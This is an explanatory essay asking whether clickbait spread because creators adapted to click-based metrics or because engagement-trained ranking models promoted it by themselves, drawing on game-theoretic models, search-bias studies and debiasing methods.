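# What produced clickbait: creators adapting to the metric, or the ranking model itself

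## Clickbait, ranking models and the two explanations

Clickbait is a headline, thumbnail or opening that wins clicks by withholding or exaggerating what the content delivers. Facebook staff gave an example in 2016: "You'll Never Believe Who Tripped and Fell on the Red Carpet…" Headlines like it spread in the early 2010s on platforms that ordered content by clicks and other signs of engagement. It is not obvious who is responsible when a reader sees one, because somebody wrote the headline to draw clicks and a machine-learning system then placed it above several hundred other posts. Engineers had built that system to predict clicks, and it had learned from the clicks of earlier readers.

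One explanation for the spread of clickbait is that writers learned what the ranking model rewarded and produced more of it. Another is that the model itself moved clickbait headlines up the feed, and would have done so even if no writer had tried to adapt to it.

### What counts as clickbait

Facebook's 2016 definition of clickbait has two criteria. Peysakhovich and Hendrix (2016), in *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed*, describe how the company sorted tens of thousands of headlines by asking whether the headline withholds information needed to understand what the article is about, and whether it exaggerates the article and so creates misleading expectations. The red-carpet headline withholds who tripped and what happened. "Apples Are Actually Bad For You?!" exaggerates, since apples are bad only for people who eat too many every day. The announcement joins the two criteria with "and",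 but it applies only one of them to each example. According to Gonzales, in *Facebook's anti-clickbait measures looking to be more precise*, Facebook began in May 2017 to treat them as two separate signals, either of which is enough.

Digital Trends' *Facebook steps up its fight to eradicate clickbait from your feed* (2016) immediately objected to the withholding half of the definition. It argued that a headline can leave something out merely to pique curiosity, and that Facebook was judging articles by their headlines. The objection is fair for withholding but weaker for exaggeration, because nobody can tell that a headline exaggerates without knowing what the article contains. *Clickbait Links*, the current guideline from Facebook's parent company, Meta, partly meets the objection by making misleading expectations the defining feature and listing withholding as one way to create them.

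The choice affects any count of clickbait, because a count based on wording will include some articles that readers were glad to have opened. Facebook's earlier method used behaviour instead. El-Arini and Tang (2014), in *News Feed FYI*, proposed to look at whether people who clicked a link came straight back to Facebook, and at how many of them went on to like, comment on or share the story. They also reported an initial survey in which people preferred, 80% of the time, headlines that helped them decide whether to read the full article. The post gives no sample size, so the exact figure deserves little weight, but readers clicked on one kind of headline and said they preferred another. This is the basic problem with using clicks as a proxy, a measurable signal that a platform optimises in place of what it wants, such as reader satisfaction.

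Engagement bait differs from clickbait in that it asks outright for likes, shares, votes or comments. *Fighting Engagement Bait on Facebook* (Silverman and Huang, 2017) gives the example "LIKE this if you're an Aries!" Facebook distinguished five types, which SiliconANGLE's *Facebook demotes spammy posts begging for likes and comments* (2017) lists as vote, react, share, tag and comment baiting. It exempted posts that ask for help or advice, such as help finding a missing child. Engagement bait hides nothing from the reader, and it can raise a post's count of likes or comments without anyone opening a link. Evidence about engagement bait is therefore weak evidence about clickbait, and vice versa, although both can increase a post's reach.

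### How a feed ranks posts

A ranking model is the learned system that scores each item for a user and orders the feed by those scores. It is part of a four-step cycle. People choose a target signal, the model learns to predict that signal from past behaviour, the system scores and sorts the available items, and users' responses become new training data. Facebook (2021) illustrates most of the cycle with an imaginary user, Juan. His friend Wei has posted a photo of a cocker spaniel, his friend Saanvi has posted a video of her morning run, and his favourite Page (a public profile run by a publisher, business or group) has posted an article about the Milky Way.

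A platform has to choose a target first because its real goal can't guide the ranking of individual posts. Facebook's stated aim is long-term value for Juan. No one can observe how much long-term value a single dog photo adds, but the company can log a like or a click within seconds. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) that goals such as advertising revenue or returning users are of little use when a system has to pick the next post, so platforms fall back on engagement, meaning any score that depends only on what users do from moment to moment.

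Engineers then train models to predict those actions. The inputs include the type of post, its age, and the viewer's past interactions with its author. If Juan often interacts with Saanvi and watches more videos than he looks at photos, the model predicts that he is more likely to like the running video than the spaniel. A large platform makes many such predictions at once. Meta says Facebook's feed uses over 100 prediction models, including ones for clicks, comments, shares and viewing time.

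In the scoring step the system multiplies each predicted probability by a weight and adds up the results:

V = w₁Y₁ + w₂Y₂ + … + wₖYₖ

Here each Y is the predicted probability of one action, each w is the weight on that action, and V is the post's score for that viewer at that time. Facebook says it sets the weights partly by using surveys in which people report which interactions they found meaningful. For each user, the system starts from more than 1,000 posts a day, cuts them to about 500 with a lightweight model, scores those with larger neural networks, sorts them, and adjusts the order so that the feed does not show, say, several videos in a row.

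The weights people assign to clicks and shares can change which headline ranks first, even when the model's predictions stay the same. Suppose the model predicts a 10% chance that Juan clicks on a teasing headline and a 0.5% chance that he shares it, against 6% and 1.2% for a plain headline. If only clicks count, the teasing headline ranks higher. If a share counts ten times as much as a click, the plain headline ranks higher, with a score of 0.18 against 0.15.

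The system records whatever Juan does next, and engineers use that record to train later versions of the model. Narayanan calls this record the fuel of the recommendation engine. It is a biased sample of Juan's tastes, because he can click only on what the feed has shown him and people tend to pay more attention to posts near the top. The system has to separate the effect of position from real preference.

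The parts of this cycle change at different speeds. YouTube ranked videos by click-through rate (the share of people who click on a video when they see it offered) until 2012, and then by expected watch time, which was still its main target when the Knight First Amendment Institute published Narayanan's essay in 2023. The models change much faster. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a description that the company updated in June 2026, says that the models and their inputs "change frequently". Weights lie in between. In *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm*, which the Knight Institute published after Twitter released its code in 2023, Narayanan observed that platforms tend to adjust their weights often, and that Twitter had already revised its published file once. The target is therefore only loosely fixed, since the kinds of behaviour that a platform counts may stay the same for years while the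 weight on each one changes.

"Fixed proxy" and "learned ranker" therefore describe different layers of one system. People who complain that publishers gamed the click metric and people who complain that a learned model promoted clickbait may be describing the same feed at the same time. Either layer can change without the other. The code that X, formerly Twitter, released in January 2026 ranks posts with a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, instead of hand-engineered features. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) describes the system as still ordering posts by predicted engagement.

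In 2010, before its feed had a learned layer, Facebook ranked posts with a formula called EdgeRank. Engineers set by hand how much a photo should count relative to a text post and how to measure the closeness of two users. Machine learning replaced EdgeRank with a model that learned from data which types of post to rank highest for each user.

### The two explanations

The creator explanation is that creators responded to incentives. A creator is anyone who makes content that a platform ranks, such as a publisher, video maker or page owner. Creators can see which of their posts spread widely, and many had strong reasons to care. Poynter (2016) noted that many publishers relied on Facebook for a large proportion of their traffic. On this account, creators noticed that teasing headlines brought reach, wrote more of them and copied each other, until the content pool (all the items the ranking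 model can choose from at a given time) was full of clickbait. Even a simple ranking, such as EdgeRank or a list of the day's most-clicked links, could have drawn the same response, because creators only need to know that clicks bring reach. Silverman and Huang describe engagement bait similarly, as a tactic that seeks to take advantage of the News Feed algorithm.

The ranking-model explanation doesn't require creators to have any such knowledge. In almost any pool of headlines, some withhold information or exaggerate, as tabloid headlines did long before feeds existed. If readers click on those more often than on plain ones, a model trained to predict clicks will give them higher scores, and the feed will put them at the top. Engineers don't have to program the model to favor clickbait or even to identify it, because the model can rely on any features that correlate with clicks. El-Arini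 and Tang described this process in 2014, writing that posts with such headlines get many clicks, and so the feed shows them to more people and higher up. This happens whatever the publisher's motive was.

Many real cases fit both accounts. Narayanan thinks online advertisements featuring earwax or toenail fungus are almost certainly a product of optimising click-through rates, and he adds that advertisers have learned to exploit that optimisation. He distrusts either-or explanations of social media and prefers to describe effects that emerge from people and algorithms together. Such doubts lead to two rival views. One is that readers wanted clickbait, and creators and models both served that demand. The other is that creators, models and readers form a loop, so the blame cannot be divided among them.

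### Two tests that separate them

A fixed-content comparison ranks the same pool of content in two ways, for instance by predicted clicks and by time of posting, and counts the clickbait near the top of each list. Creators cannot account for any difference, because both lists draw on the same posts. If more clickbait appears near the top of the click-ranked list, the ranking model is promoting it. However, the result depends on the second ordering, and a chronological feed is not neutral. Facebook points out that without ranking, people who post frequently can bury everyone else. A clickbait publisher that posts every ten minutes would therefore do well in a chronological feed. The comparison also does not show how the clickbait got into the pool.

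The creator response is the change in what creators produce after the ranking rule changes. Measuring it requires data on what creators post rather than what readers see, because a platform that demotes clickbait will clear it from the top of feeds at once, even if every publisher keeps writing it. It also requires an estimate of what creators would have posted under the old rule. Platforms expect creators to respond. When Facebook announced stricter demotions for Pages that repeatedly used engagement bait, it phased them in over several weeks to give publishers time to adapt. Meta's list of the predictions used to rank its feed also includes one about creator behaviour, which is how likely a user's interactions with a Page's post are to encourage the Page's administrator to share more content that the user will value.

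Both tests can come out positive, and then the two effects measured separately do not add up to the total. Suppose that 10% of a pool is clickbait and that click ranking raises its share at the top of the feed to 30%. A year later creators have adapted, the pool is 20% clickbait, and the same ranking preference yields about 50% at the top. The total rise, from 10%, is 40 percentage points. Ranking alone, on the old pool, accounts for 20 of them, and creators alone, without click ranking, account for 10. The remaining 10 points require both causes together. A researcher who runs only one of the tests may credit those points to whichever cause it measures.

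### Four ways a proxy can fail

Both explanations describe a proxy that stopped tracking what the platform wanted, a kind of failure that goes by the name of Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, divide such failures into four kinds:

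- Regressional Goodhart: selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for its error, so the top-scoring items are on average less good than their scores suggest.
- Extremal Goodhart: selection pushes into a region where the proxy no longer tracks the goal as it did, much as a wind gauge may misread a storm stronger than its design allows for.
- Causal Goodhart: intervening on the proxy, or on something tied to it, breaks its link with the goal, as when a school raises its pupils' marks by altering the mark sheet.
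- Adversarial Goodhart: an agent with other goals makes the proxy fail, as in the possibly legendary story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

Selection alone can produce regressional and extremal effects, and a ranking model selects every time it sorts a feed. Adversarial effects require a second party, most obviously creators. These effects don't cleanly separate the two explanations, however, because in Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme an adversary causes harm through the other three effects: it can worsen the proxy's ordinary error, push the system to extremes, or tamper with the causes of the measurement.

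## The case that creators adapted to the metric

Creators' income depended on reach, and a teasing headline was an easier way to get reach than a better article. That incentive was enough to make clicks a bad measure of reader satisfaction, even if creators wished Facebook or YouTube no harm. This is the core of the creator explanation, which economists and computer scientists have since formalized.

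### How reach turns into clickbait

Creators can earn money from reach even when the platform pays them nothing. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) cites a forecast by the market researcher EMARKETER that social media creators in the United States will get 59% of their 2026 revenue from sponsored content, 24.4% from platform payouts and 8.2% from affiliate marketing, in which a creator earns commission on products. Platforms that do pay often pay by volume. *After One-Click Video* (Zou and Xu, 2026) reports that YouTube gives creators 55% of the net advertising revenue from long videos, and that TikTok set up a fixed fund of $200 million in 2020 and split it by share of views. The viral publishers of the early 2010s earned their money mostly from advertisements on their own pages, but that income also rose with every visitor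 a feed sent them.

Creators may adapt to the metric even when they don't expect to earn money. Chen and colleagues cite Srinivasan (2024), who found that anonymous creators on Reddit remained highly responsive to attention although they had little chance of turning it into money or reputation. The creator explanation can therefore apply to ordinary users as well as businesses.

Creators also get quick feedback on what works. Zou and Xu, who make short videos professionally, give an illustrative example in which a video platform shows a new item to about 100 people, then to about 500 if it outperforms similar items, and so on through larger pools. Nguyen (2025), in *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic*, analyses such trials and finds that the incentive depends on how steeply the chance of passing rises with the share of viewers who respond. The rise can be very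 steep. If a post needs 10 clicks from its first 100 viewers, for example, a new headline that raises each viewer's chance of clicking from 8% to 12% raises the post's chance of passing from about 28% to about 77%.

The trial cannot show whether the extra clicks came from the headline or the article. Nguyen's definition of quality does not separate presentation from content either, because it covers everything that makes a viewer more likely to respond. Skill with titles and thumbnails therefore counts as quality, along with research and editing.

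Once a headline style works, others can copy it. The viral site Upworthy became known for "you'll never guess what happened next" headlines, a style that later spread across mainstream outlets, according to *Click it or Leave it* (2026). *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes the general pattern as creators shifting towards formats known to win engagement, such as sensational or emotionally charged ones. Copying makes this possible without expertise, because a page owner who imitates whatever spread last week will adapt to the metric without knowing what it is.

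Finally, a creator can make a post more sensational by changing a few words, while checking its facts takes time. Demand Media, which Zou and Xu treat as a forerunner of today's mass-produced video, built a business on cheap production. It used algorithms to find search terms with high advertising prices, paid freelancers $15 to $20 per piece, and published more than 4,000 articles and videos a day. In 2011 Google changed its search ranking to target low-quality sites of this kind, which affected about 11.8% of queries in the United States. Demand Media produced thin content more than clickbait, and it wrote for search engines rather than feeds. Still, it chose topics by their expected earnings before any model had ranked the articles.

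Zou and Xu also use a toy model to separate the effect of more content from that of content tailored to the metric. At the start, 5% of new items are good. If the amount of new content triples and the additional items are mediocre, the top pool still consists almost entirely of good content. If the additional items are all just good enough on the trial metrics to pass, good content falls to about 7% of the top pool. The platform selects content the same way in both cases, so the difference comes from the creators. Zou and Xu chose the parameters for illustration, so the 7% is not an empirical estimate.

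### A game between creators

The most developed version of the argument is a model by Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024). Every piece of content in it has two dimensions, quality (q) and gaming tricks (g). On a video platform that ranks by clicks, q is how good the video is and g is how flashy or sensational its title and thumbnail are. Engagement rises with both. The user's utility, meaning how much the user gets out of the content, rises with quality and falls with gaming. In the simplest version the functions are linear:

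Engagement: M = q + g

User utility: u = q − g/t + α

Creator's cost: q + γg, with γ at least 0 and less than 1

Here t is the user's tolerance for tricks, α is what the user gets from content that took no effort, and γ is the effort a unit of gaming takes relative to a unit of quality. A unit of either adds the same engagement, so when γ is below 1, gaming takes less effort for the same engagement. The general model drops the linearity but still assumes that a creator always gains more engagement per unit of effort from gaming than from quality, since otherwise creators would have no reason to use tricks.

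The game has four stages:

1. Each creator chooses a level of quality and a level of gaming, without seeing what the others choose.
2. A user arrives, with a certain tolerance for tricks.
3. The platform sets aside any item that would give this user negative utility, and recommends the item with the highest engagement among the rest.
4. The user consumes that item, and its creator wins a prize of 1. If no item is acceptable, the user consumes nothing.

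Every creator puts resources into making content, including those who lose. A creator who knew a rival's exact choice could beat it with slightly more engagement, so creators do not settle on one fixed kind of content. Immorlica and colleagues prove that there is always an equilibrium in which each creator randomises over levels of quality and gaming, and none could do better by choosing differently.

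### What the model predicts

The first result (Theorem 3) is that if all users have the same tolerance for gaming, and gaming takes some effort, an item with more gaming than another has at least as much quality. Once an item has as many tricks as users will accept, a creator who adds another must also add enough quality to keep them from refusing it. The creator adds no more quality than that because gaming takes less effort. One would therefore expect good articles to carry clickbait headlines too. With several kinds of users, the relationship holds among items aimed at the same kind, but not necessarily across all content.

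Immorlica and colleagues checked this on survey data that Milli and colleagues had collected from 1,730 Twitter users, who answered questions about the top ten tweets in their personalised feed and in their chronological feed. The check uses a reader's rating of how angry the author seemed, from 0 to 4, to represent gaming, and the number of favorites to represent quality. The rank correlations between the two were positive but small:

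| Tweets | Engagement-ranked feed | Chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.131 | 0.086 |
| Political | 0.092 | 0.138 |
| Not political | 0.048 | 0.004 |

All but the last figure are statistically significant. The signs of the correlations fit the theorem, but they support it only weakly because favorites are a form of engagement. If angry tweets attract more favorites, the same correlations would appear without any difference in quality. Anger is also a different tactic from withholding or exaggerating what an article contains.

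More surprisingly, Theorem 4 shows that when users are alike, the average quality of what they consume falls as gaming becomes more expensive. A small example shows why. Let engagement be q + g, where q is quality and g is gaming, and let the user's utility be q − g, which must not be negative. Quality costs 0.1 per unit, gaming costs c per unit, and the prize is 1. As long as c is below 0.1, a creator who wants the most engagement for a given budget will raise gaming until it equals quality, the most the user will accept. Each unit of quality, with its matching unit of gaming, then costs 0.1 + c. No creator will spend more than the prize, so the most quality a creator will produce is 1/(0.1 + c), which falls as c rises.

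| Cost of a unit of gaming (c) | Most quality | Gaming | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.02 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 16.7 |
| 0.08 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 11.1 |
| 0.12 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

When c rises from 0.02 to 0.08, creators keep using tricks, which are still cheaper than quality, but spend more of the budget on them. A creator who spends the whole prize on quality gets an engagement of 10 and loses to a rival who splits it between quality and tricks. These figures illustrate the logic of Theorem 4 but don't describe the full equilibrium, in which creators randomise and usually spend less than the whole prize.

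Immorlica and colleagues conclude from this that a platform may raise the quality of what people consume by publishing its metric, because gaming takes less effort when creators don't have to work out what the metric rewards. The last row of the table shows a limit to that advice. The theorem applies only while gaming takes less effort than quality as a way to gain engagement. At c = 0.12 it no longer does, so creators in the example drop the tricks and can produce 10 units of quality again. A small penalty on clickbait may therefore backfire, but a large enough one may still work.

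Two further results compare engagement ranking with other ways of ranking, and let creators respond to each. Theorem 7 of Immorlica and colleagues compares it with ranking by quality, an idealised alternative because platforms can't observe quality directly. It shows that engagement ranking can produce less engagement than quality ranking. In the proof, tricks take no effort and users fall into many groups with very different tolerances for them, so a creator has to aim at one group. With N groups, a creator can expect to win only about 1/N of the users, so creators invest less as N grows and quality approaches zero. The proof also keeps the tolerances low enough that tricks cannot make up for the lost quality. The result depends on users differing, since engagement ranking produces at least as much engagement as quality ranking when all users are alike.

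Theorem 9 shows that engagement ranking leaves users strictly worse off than picking at random among acceptable items, if users are alike and get some utility from content that takes no effort to make (α above zero). The reasoning is simplest when tricks also take no effort. Under engagement ranking, creators add tricks until the user is barely willing to consume the item, which leaves the user with zero utility. Under random ranking, tricks don't improve an item's chance of being picked, so creators don't add any and the user gets α. If α is zero or negative, users get zero under either method. If users differ, either method can be better for them.

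The platform in these results ranks without error, so engagement ranking gets the most engagement possible from any fixed pool of content. Its losses in Theorem 7 arise entirely because creators change the pool. This is strong theoretical support for the creator explanation, but it does not rule out the ranking rule as a cause. Given two items of equal quality that the user would accept, the platform in this game always recommends the one with more tricks, whether or not its creator was trying to game the metric.

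### Readers who cannot judge in advance

Users in the model never consume anything that leaves them worse off. This fits a tweet, which people can read at a glance, better than a misleading headline, which gets the click before the reader has seen the article. For their YouTube example, Immorlica and colleagues reinterpret the condition so that a user with negative utility quits the platform instead of declining to click. Disappointing items can then drive users away, but the platform in the model can still identify those items in advance and never recommends them.

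The assumption makes a large difference. If users in the small example cannot judge an article until they have clicked, nothing forces quality to keep up with gaming. At c = 0.02, a creator can spend the whole prize on the headline and produce 50 units of gaming with no quality, well above the earlier maximum of 16.7. Theorem 3's link between quality and gaming disappears. Theorem 4's warning no longer applies either, because there is no quality left to lose and a higher c only reduces gaming. For headlines that truly deceive, making tricks harder is therefore the sensible policy.

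Real readers fall between these extremes because they often notice the deception right after clicking. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025), a study of news recommendation, notes that a clickbait strategy often raises the click-through rate but may also raise the share of clicks that readers cancel. A metric that tracks cancelled clicks would restore part of the pressure for quality that the model assumes.

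Chujyo, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *An attention economy model of co-evolution between content quality and audience selectivity*, treat judging content as work that readers may or may not find worthwhile. Each of m providers makes one item, either with effort or without, and earns the same amount per view in both cases. Readers have attention for only a fraction σ of the items. They can sample at random, or pay a cost c_A to seek out the good ones, which are worth b_H to them against b_L for the others. High quality can survive only if

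mσ(1 − σ)(b_H − b_L) > c_A

With 20 items, enough attention for half of them and a quality gap of 1, the left side is 5. If the cost of being selective is 10, readers stop looking for quality and providers stop making it. If the gap is 3 and the cost is 2, the left side is 15 and quality can survive. For one such set of values, the formulas give a stable mix in which about 93% of providers make an effort but only about 4% of readers are selective.

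This model has no learned ranking, so it supports the claim that creators' incentives alone can fill a content pool with low-effort material. But avoiding collapse does not depend on creators' pay or costs in the model, so if readers cannot tell good from bad with little effort, paying creators more per view will not bring quality back.

### Newer models of strategic creators

Other models from 2025 and 2026 change the rewards that creators compete for. In the model of Chen and colleagues, the platform rewards creators with exposure. The best policy for an advertising-funded platform includes showing viewers some content they would rather not watch, because the exposure motivates its creators to put in more effort. This holds even when the platform knows everything about its users and creators. A poor item high in a feed is therefore not proof that a creator gamed the metric. Creators in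 this model can respond only by improving quality. If they could also use tricks, the same exposure would presumably encourage clickbait as well.

How steeply a feed rewards the top positions matters too. Immorlica and colleagues assume that one creator wins each user outright. *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity* (Golrezaei, Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2026) compares ways of dividing exposure among ranked creators. Giving all of it to the top item maximises the quality that users see. But when each further improvement is harder to make than the one before, the average quality of everything submitted is highest if every creator except the last gets an equal share. Two platforms with the same metric could therefore end up with different content pools if they divide exposure differently. The paper's contest ranks by quality, however. In a contest for clicks, a steep reward for first place would go to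 whoever wrote the most clickable headline.

Zhu, Xie and Cheung (2025), in *Entry Barriers in Content Markets*, show how content can get worse without any gaming. If the total reward is fixed at 1 and any number of creators can join, the average creator among n earns at most 1/n and cannot afford to spend more than that, so average quality falls towards zero as n grows. If the platform shares the reward in proportion to quality, whether a creator joins depends on how cheaply they can make very low-quality content. Charging an entry fee and adding it to the reward can raise quality, but this assumes that the platform can reward quality itself. A platform that rewards clicks would attract people who are good at getting clicks.

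*Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (2026) studies publishers who compete for attribution in AI-written answers rather than for clicks. Publishers who once edited pages to rise in a list of links now have a reason to edit them so that an AI system cites them. A teasing headline may not help much with that, but the incentive to adapt to whatever brings visibility is the same.

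*Lower Bias, Higher Welfare* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2025) drops the assumption that the ranking model is perfect. In the paper, the platform has to estimate each user's tastes from noisy ratings. Strong regularisation makes the estimates stable but misses individual tastes, while weak regularisation captures more detail but also more noise. Users' enjoyment depends on their actual tastes, but creators move their content towards the estimated ones, including any errors, because the estimates determine the ranking.

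Wang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the best level of regularisation for users who prefer popular content is lower when creators compete than when content is fixed. Simulations with film ratings from MovieLens and product reviews from Amazon supported this result. A platform that tunes its ranking model on last year's posts may therefore choose the wrong settings for the posts creators write in response.

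## The case that the ranking model favours clickbait by itself

A ranking model trained on clicks can fill the top of a feed with clickbait even if no creator changes how they write. A feed shows only a few of the available items, so a small lead in predicted clicks can decide which ones people see.

### How sorting magnifies a small lead

Suppose a pool contains 1,000 items, of which 50 are clickbait. Readers click on each clickbait item 9% of the time and on every other item less than 8% of the time. A model that predicts these rates correctly and ranks items by them will put the 50 clickbait items first, so the top 20 will all be clickbait. Twenty items picked at random would include one piece of clickbait on average.

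Someone who sees all 20 clickbait items will click on 1.8 of them on average. If the best 20 ordinary items have click rates just under 8%, the same person would click on almost 1.6 of those. Replacing all 20 ordinary items with clickbait therefore gets the platform only about an eighth more clicks.

The example is extreme because its click rates don't overlap, as real ones do. Suppose instead that click rates follow a bell curve around an average of 5% for ordinary items and 6% for clickbait, each with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Many ordinary items now beat the typical clickbait item, but the top 20 still contains about six pieces of clickbait, six times as many as its share of the pool would predict. If clickbait averages 7%, the top 20 contains about 15.

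### Presentation bias in web search

This arithmetic matters only if presentation affects clicks. Research on web search had found this effect, called presentation bias, by 2010. In *Beyond position bias*, Yue, Patel and Roehrig (2010) asked whether an attractive summary draws more clicks to a Google result than its relevance would justify. They ran A/B tests that changed which words appeared in bold, according to the blog post *Google on presentation bias in search* (2010), and found substantial evidence that clicks favour results with more attractive titles. The search engine chooses what to put in bold, so the people who wrote the web pages didn't have to do anything to get the extra clicks. However, bold type is a much milder lure than a withheld name.

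Search captions with alarming words resemble clickbait, and users in one study clicked on them more often. White and Horvitz (2013), in *Captions and Biases in Diagnostic Search*, studied people who typed medical symptoms into Microsoft's search engine, Bing. They recorded mouse movements on 2,070 such searches and measured how often users clicked a result after hovering over its caption. Users clicked after 28.5% of hovers if the caption mentioned a serious illness and no harmless explanation, 9.4% if it mentioned only a harmless explanation, and 10.6% if it mentioned neither. White and Horvitz sampled hovers evenly from all ten positions on the page, so a better position doesn't explain the higher click rate.

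White and Horvitz also found that, in 189,346 symptom searches, captions that mentioned serious illnesses clustered near the top of the results. But about eight in ten of the full pages mentioned a serious condition, and that share was roughly constant from the first position to the tenth. One potential explanation, they suggest, is that people clicked on frightening captions and Bing's ranking model learned from those clicks to move the results up, whatever the pages contained.

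That would be an example of the ranking model favouring clickbait by itself, but the study doesn't prove it. White and Horvitz could not see how much weight Bing's model gave to clicks at the time. The text of links pointing to a page also affects its rank, and they found a weaker tendency for alarming link text to appear near the top.

### What a model learns from such clicks

*Clicks can be Cheating* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest account of how this could happen in a feed. It divides an item's features into exposure features, which users can see before they click, and content features, which they discover afterwards. For a video, the title and cover image are exposure features, and the content features come from the video itself.

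Let s(u, i) be the score that a trained model gives to item i for user u. Suppose item i has attractive exposure features but disappointing content, while item j has less attractive exposure features and satisfying content. The model has what Wang and colleagues call the clickbait issue if

s(u, i) > s(u, j)

This defines a fault in the ranking. A model that ranked the satisfying items first would not have this fault, even if the pool were full of misleading titles.

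Wang and colleagues argue that giving the model better information about content won't fix the fault as long as the training target is clicks. Users haven't seen the content when they decide, so their clicks depend mostly on the title and cover, and a model trained to predict clicks will rely on them. Zhu, Ma and Li (2023), in *Causal Inference in Recommender Systems*, ask whether the user would still have clicked if the title had described the video accurately. This can't be determined from click records, which cover only what people did with the titles they saw. A model fitted to those records cannot distinguish clicks that came from interest in the content from clicks that came from a misleading title, and it may recommend too many videos with sensational titles.

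The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose leaves the click data alone and changes the score at the moment of ranking. They train two predictors together, one on all of an item's features and one on its exposure features only. Call their outputs the item score and the title score, with the title score squeezed to lie between 0 and 1. Multiplying the two gives the ordinary prediction. The system then estimates what the prediction would have been if it had known only the title and cover, by multiplying the title score by the user's average item score, c. It subtracts this from the ordinary prediction:

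corrected score = item score × title score − c × title score

With c at 0.5 and invented scores for two items, the correction reverses their order:

| Item | Item score | Title score | Ordinary prediction | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teasing title, weak content | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| Plain title, good content | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.18 |

The correction is only partial. The corrected score equals (item score − c) × title score, so a more attractive title still raises the score of any item that is better than the user's average, and lowers it only for items that are worse.

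Wang and colleagues tested the method on two public datasets, TikTok and the news dataset Adressa, with about 1.4 to 1.5 million clicks each. They held back some clicks that ended in what they count as a like and checked how high each model ranked the clicked items. They scored the rankings with NDCG@10, which gives credit for each of these items in the top ten and more credit for a higher place. The score rose from 0.0333 to 0.0370 on TikTok (11.11%) and from 0.0817 to 0.0878 on Adressa (7.47%). On Adressa, the corrected model also recommended fewer of the items that people often clicked but seldom liked.

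These gains support the ranking-model explanation because the comparison held the content fixed. Disappointing items therefore got some of their places because of the ordinary model itself.

Simpler remedies had mixed results. Removing the exposure features made the Adressa recommendations worse, presumably because most titles also contain accurate information about the article. Training only on clicks that ended in likes cut NDCG@10 on TikTok by 11.71%, which Wang and colleagues attributed to the small number of such clicks. Reordering the ordinary model's top 20 using each item's ratio of likes to clicks scored 0.0367 on TikTok, almost as good as the full correction. A platform with plenty of data on likes may not need the more elaborate method.

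The weak point of the study is its definition of a like. On Adressa, a like was any visit longer than 30 seconds, and on TikTok it was a thumbs-up, a favourite or a view to the end. By this definition, more than 60% of the TikTok items had fewer than one like for every two clicks, and Wang and colleagues conclude that clicks ending in dislike are common. But people also leave honest videos that are dull or too long, so the definition counts some of these as disappointing. It also counts some clickbait as satisfying, because a video that promises a revelation and saves it for the last second will get many complete views.

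The study also does not measure how much more clickbait the ordinary model recommended than a neutral ordering would have shown, which would require a feed experiment. The creators in both datasets may also have adapted to earlier ranking models before anyone collected the data.

### A bad target, bad predictions or changed users

People who blame the ranking model may mean that it accurately optimises a badly chosen target, that it selects the wrong items because its predictions are noisy or biased, or that it learns to change users so that they click more. Each claim needs different evidence and a different remedy.

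The only problem in the sorting example is the target. Every prediction is correct, so a more accurate model would not help, and a less accurate one would let a few ordinary items into the top 20 by mistake. Fixing the problem requires a different target, such as YouTube's move from clicks to watch time.

Clicks can be a bad target even if nobody is deceived. Some readers know that a "you'll never guess" story will disappoint them, but they click out of curiosity and later wish the feed had offered something else. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan have modelled users like these, whose clicks differ from their considered preferences. A platform cannot learn those preferences by collecting more clicks, because each click reflects the curiosity of the moment. Signals from after the click help only if the regret comes quickly. Someone who reads a celebrity story for two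 minutes and then regrets the time spent would count as satisfied in the Adressa data.

Bad predictions are a separate problem, and random noise alone does not favour clickbait. Imagine 1,000 new headlines that all have a true click rate of 5%, and a system that shows each one to 100 people. By luck, about 28 will get ten clicks or more. If the system promotes the 20 with the most clicks, its predicted click rate for them will be at least 10%, but their true rate is still 5%. Luck determined which headlines were promoted, so a plain headline was as likely to be chosen as a teasing one.

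Biased predictions can favour clickbait, if the bias is in the right direction. Oosterhuis (2022), in *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness*, describes a common model of how position distorts clicks:

P(click) = α × R + β

R is the item's relevance, meaning the probability that the user prefers it. α and β both depend on the item's position. α is how strongly clicks depend on relevance at that position, and β adds the clicks that people give to highly placed items regardless of relevance, because they trust the ranking. Suppose α is 0.6 and β is 0.1 at the top of the page, while α is 0.2 and β is 0 near the bottom. An item with a relevance of 0.3 at the top will get clicks 28% of the time, and an item with a relevance of 0.9 near the bottom only 18% of the time. A model that ranked items by these click rates would keep the less relevant item on top.

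Engineers can undo the distortion by subtracting β from the click rate and dividing by α, if they know both numbers and people behave as the formula assumes. Oosterhuis proves that this family of corrections can be unbiased only if the probability of a click has this straight-line relationship to relevance. He concludes that existing methods can't guarantee unbiased estimates for every plausible kind of click behaviour.

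A headline's effect on clicks is probably harder to correct for than the effect of position. Engineers can compare how the same item does at the top of the page for one user and near the bottom for another, but its headline usually stays the same. The two biases can also add up. If a teasing headline moves an item to a high position, the item will get still more clicks there, and a model that doesn't correct for position will overrate it further.

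Whether presentation bias is an error depends on what the model is supposed to predict. Google wanted to know which results were relevant, so a click that a result got because of its bold type was misleading evidence. If a feed's model is meant to predict clicks, the same click is accurate data, and the problem is the choice of clicks as the target.

### Can a ranking model learn to change its users?

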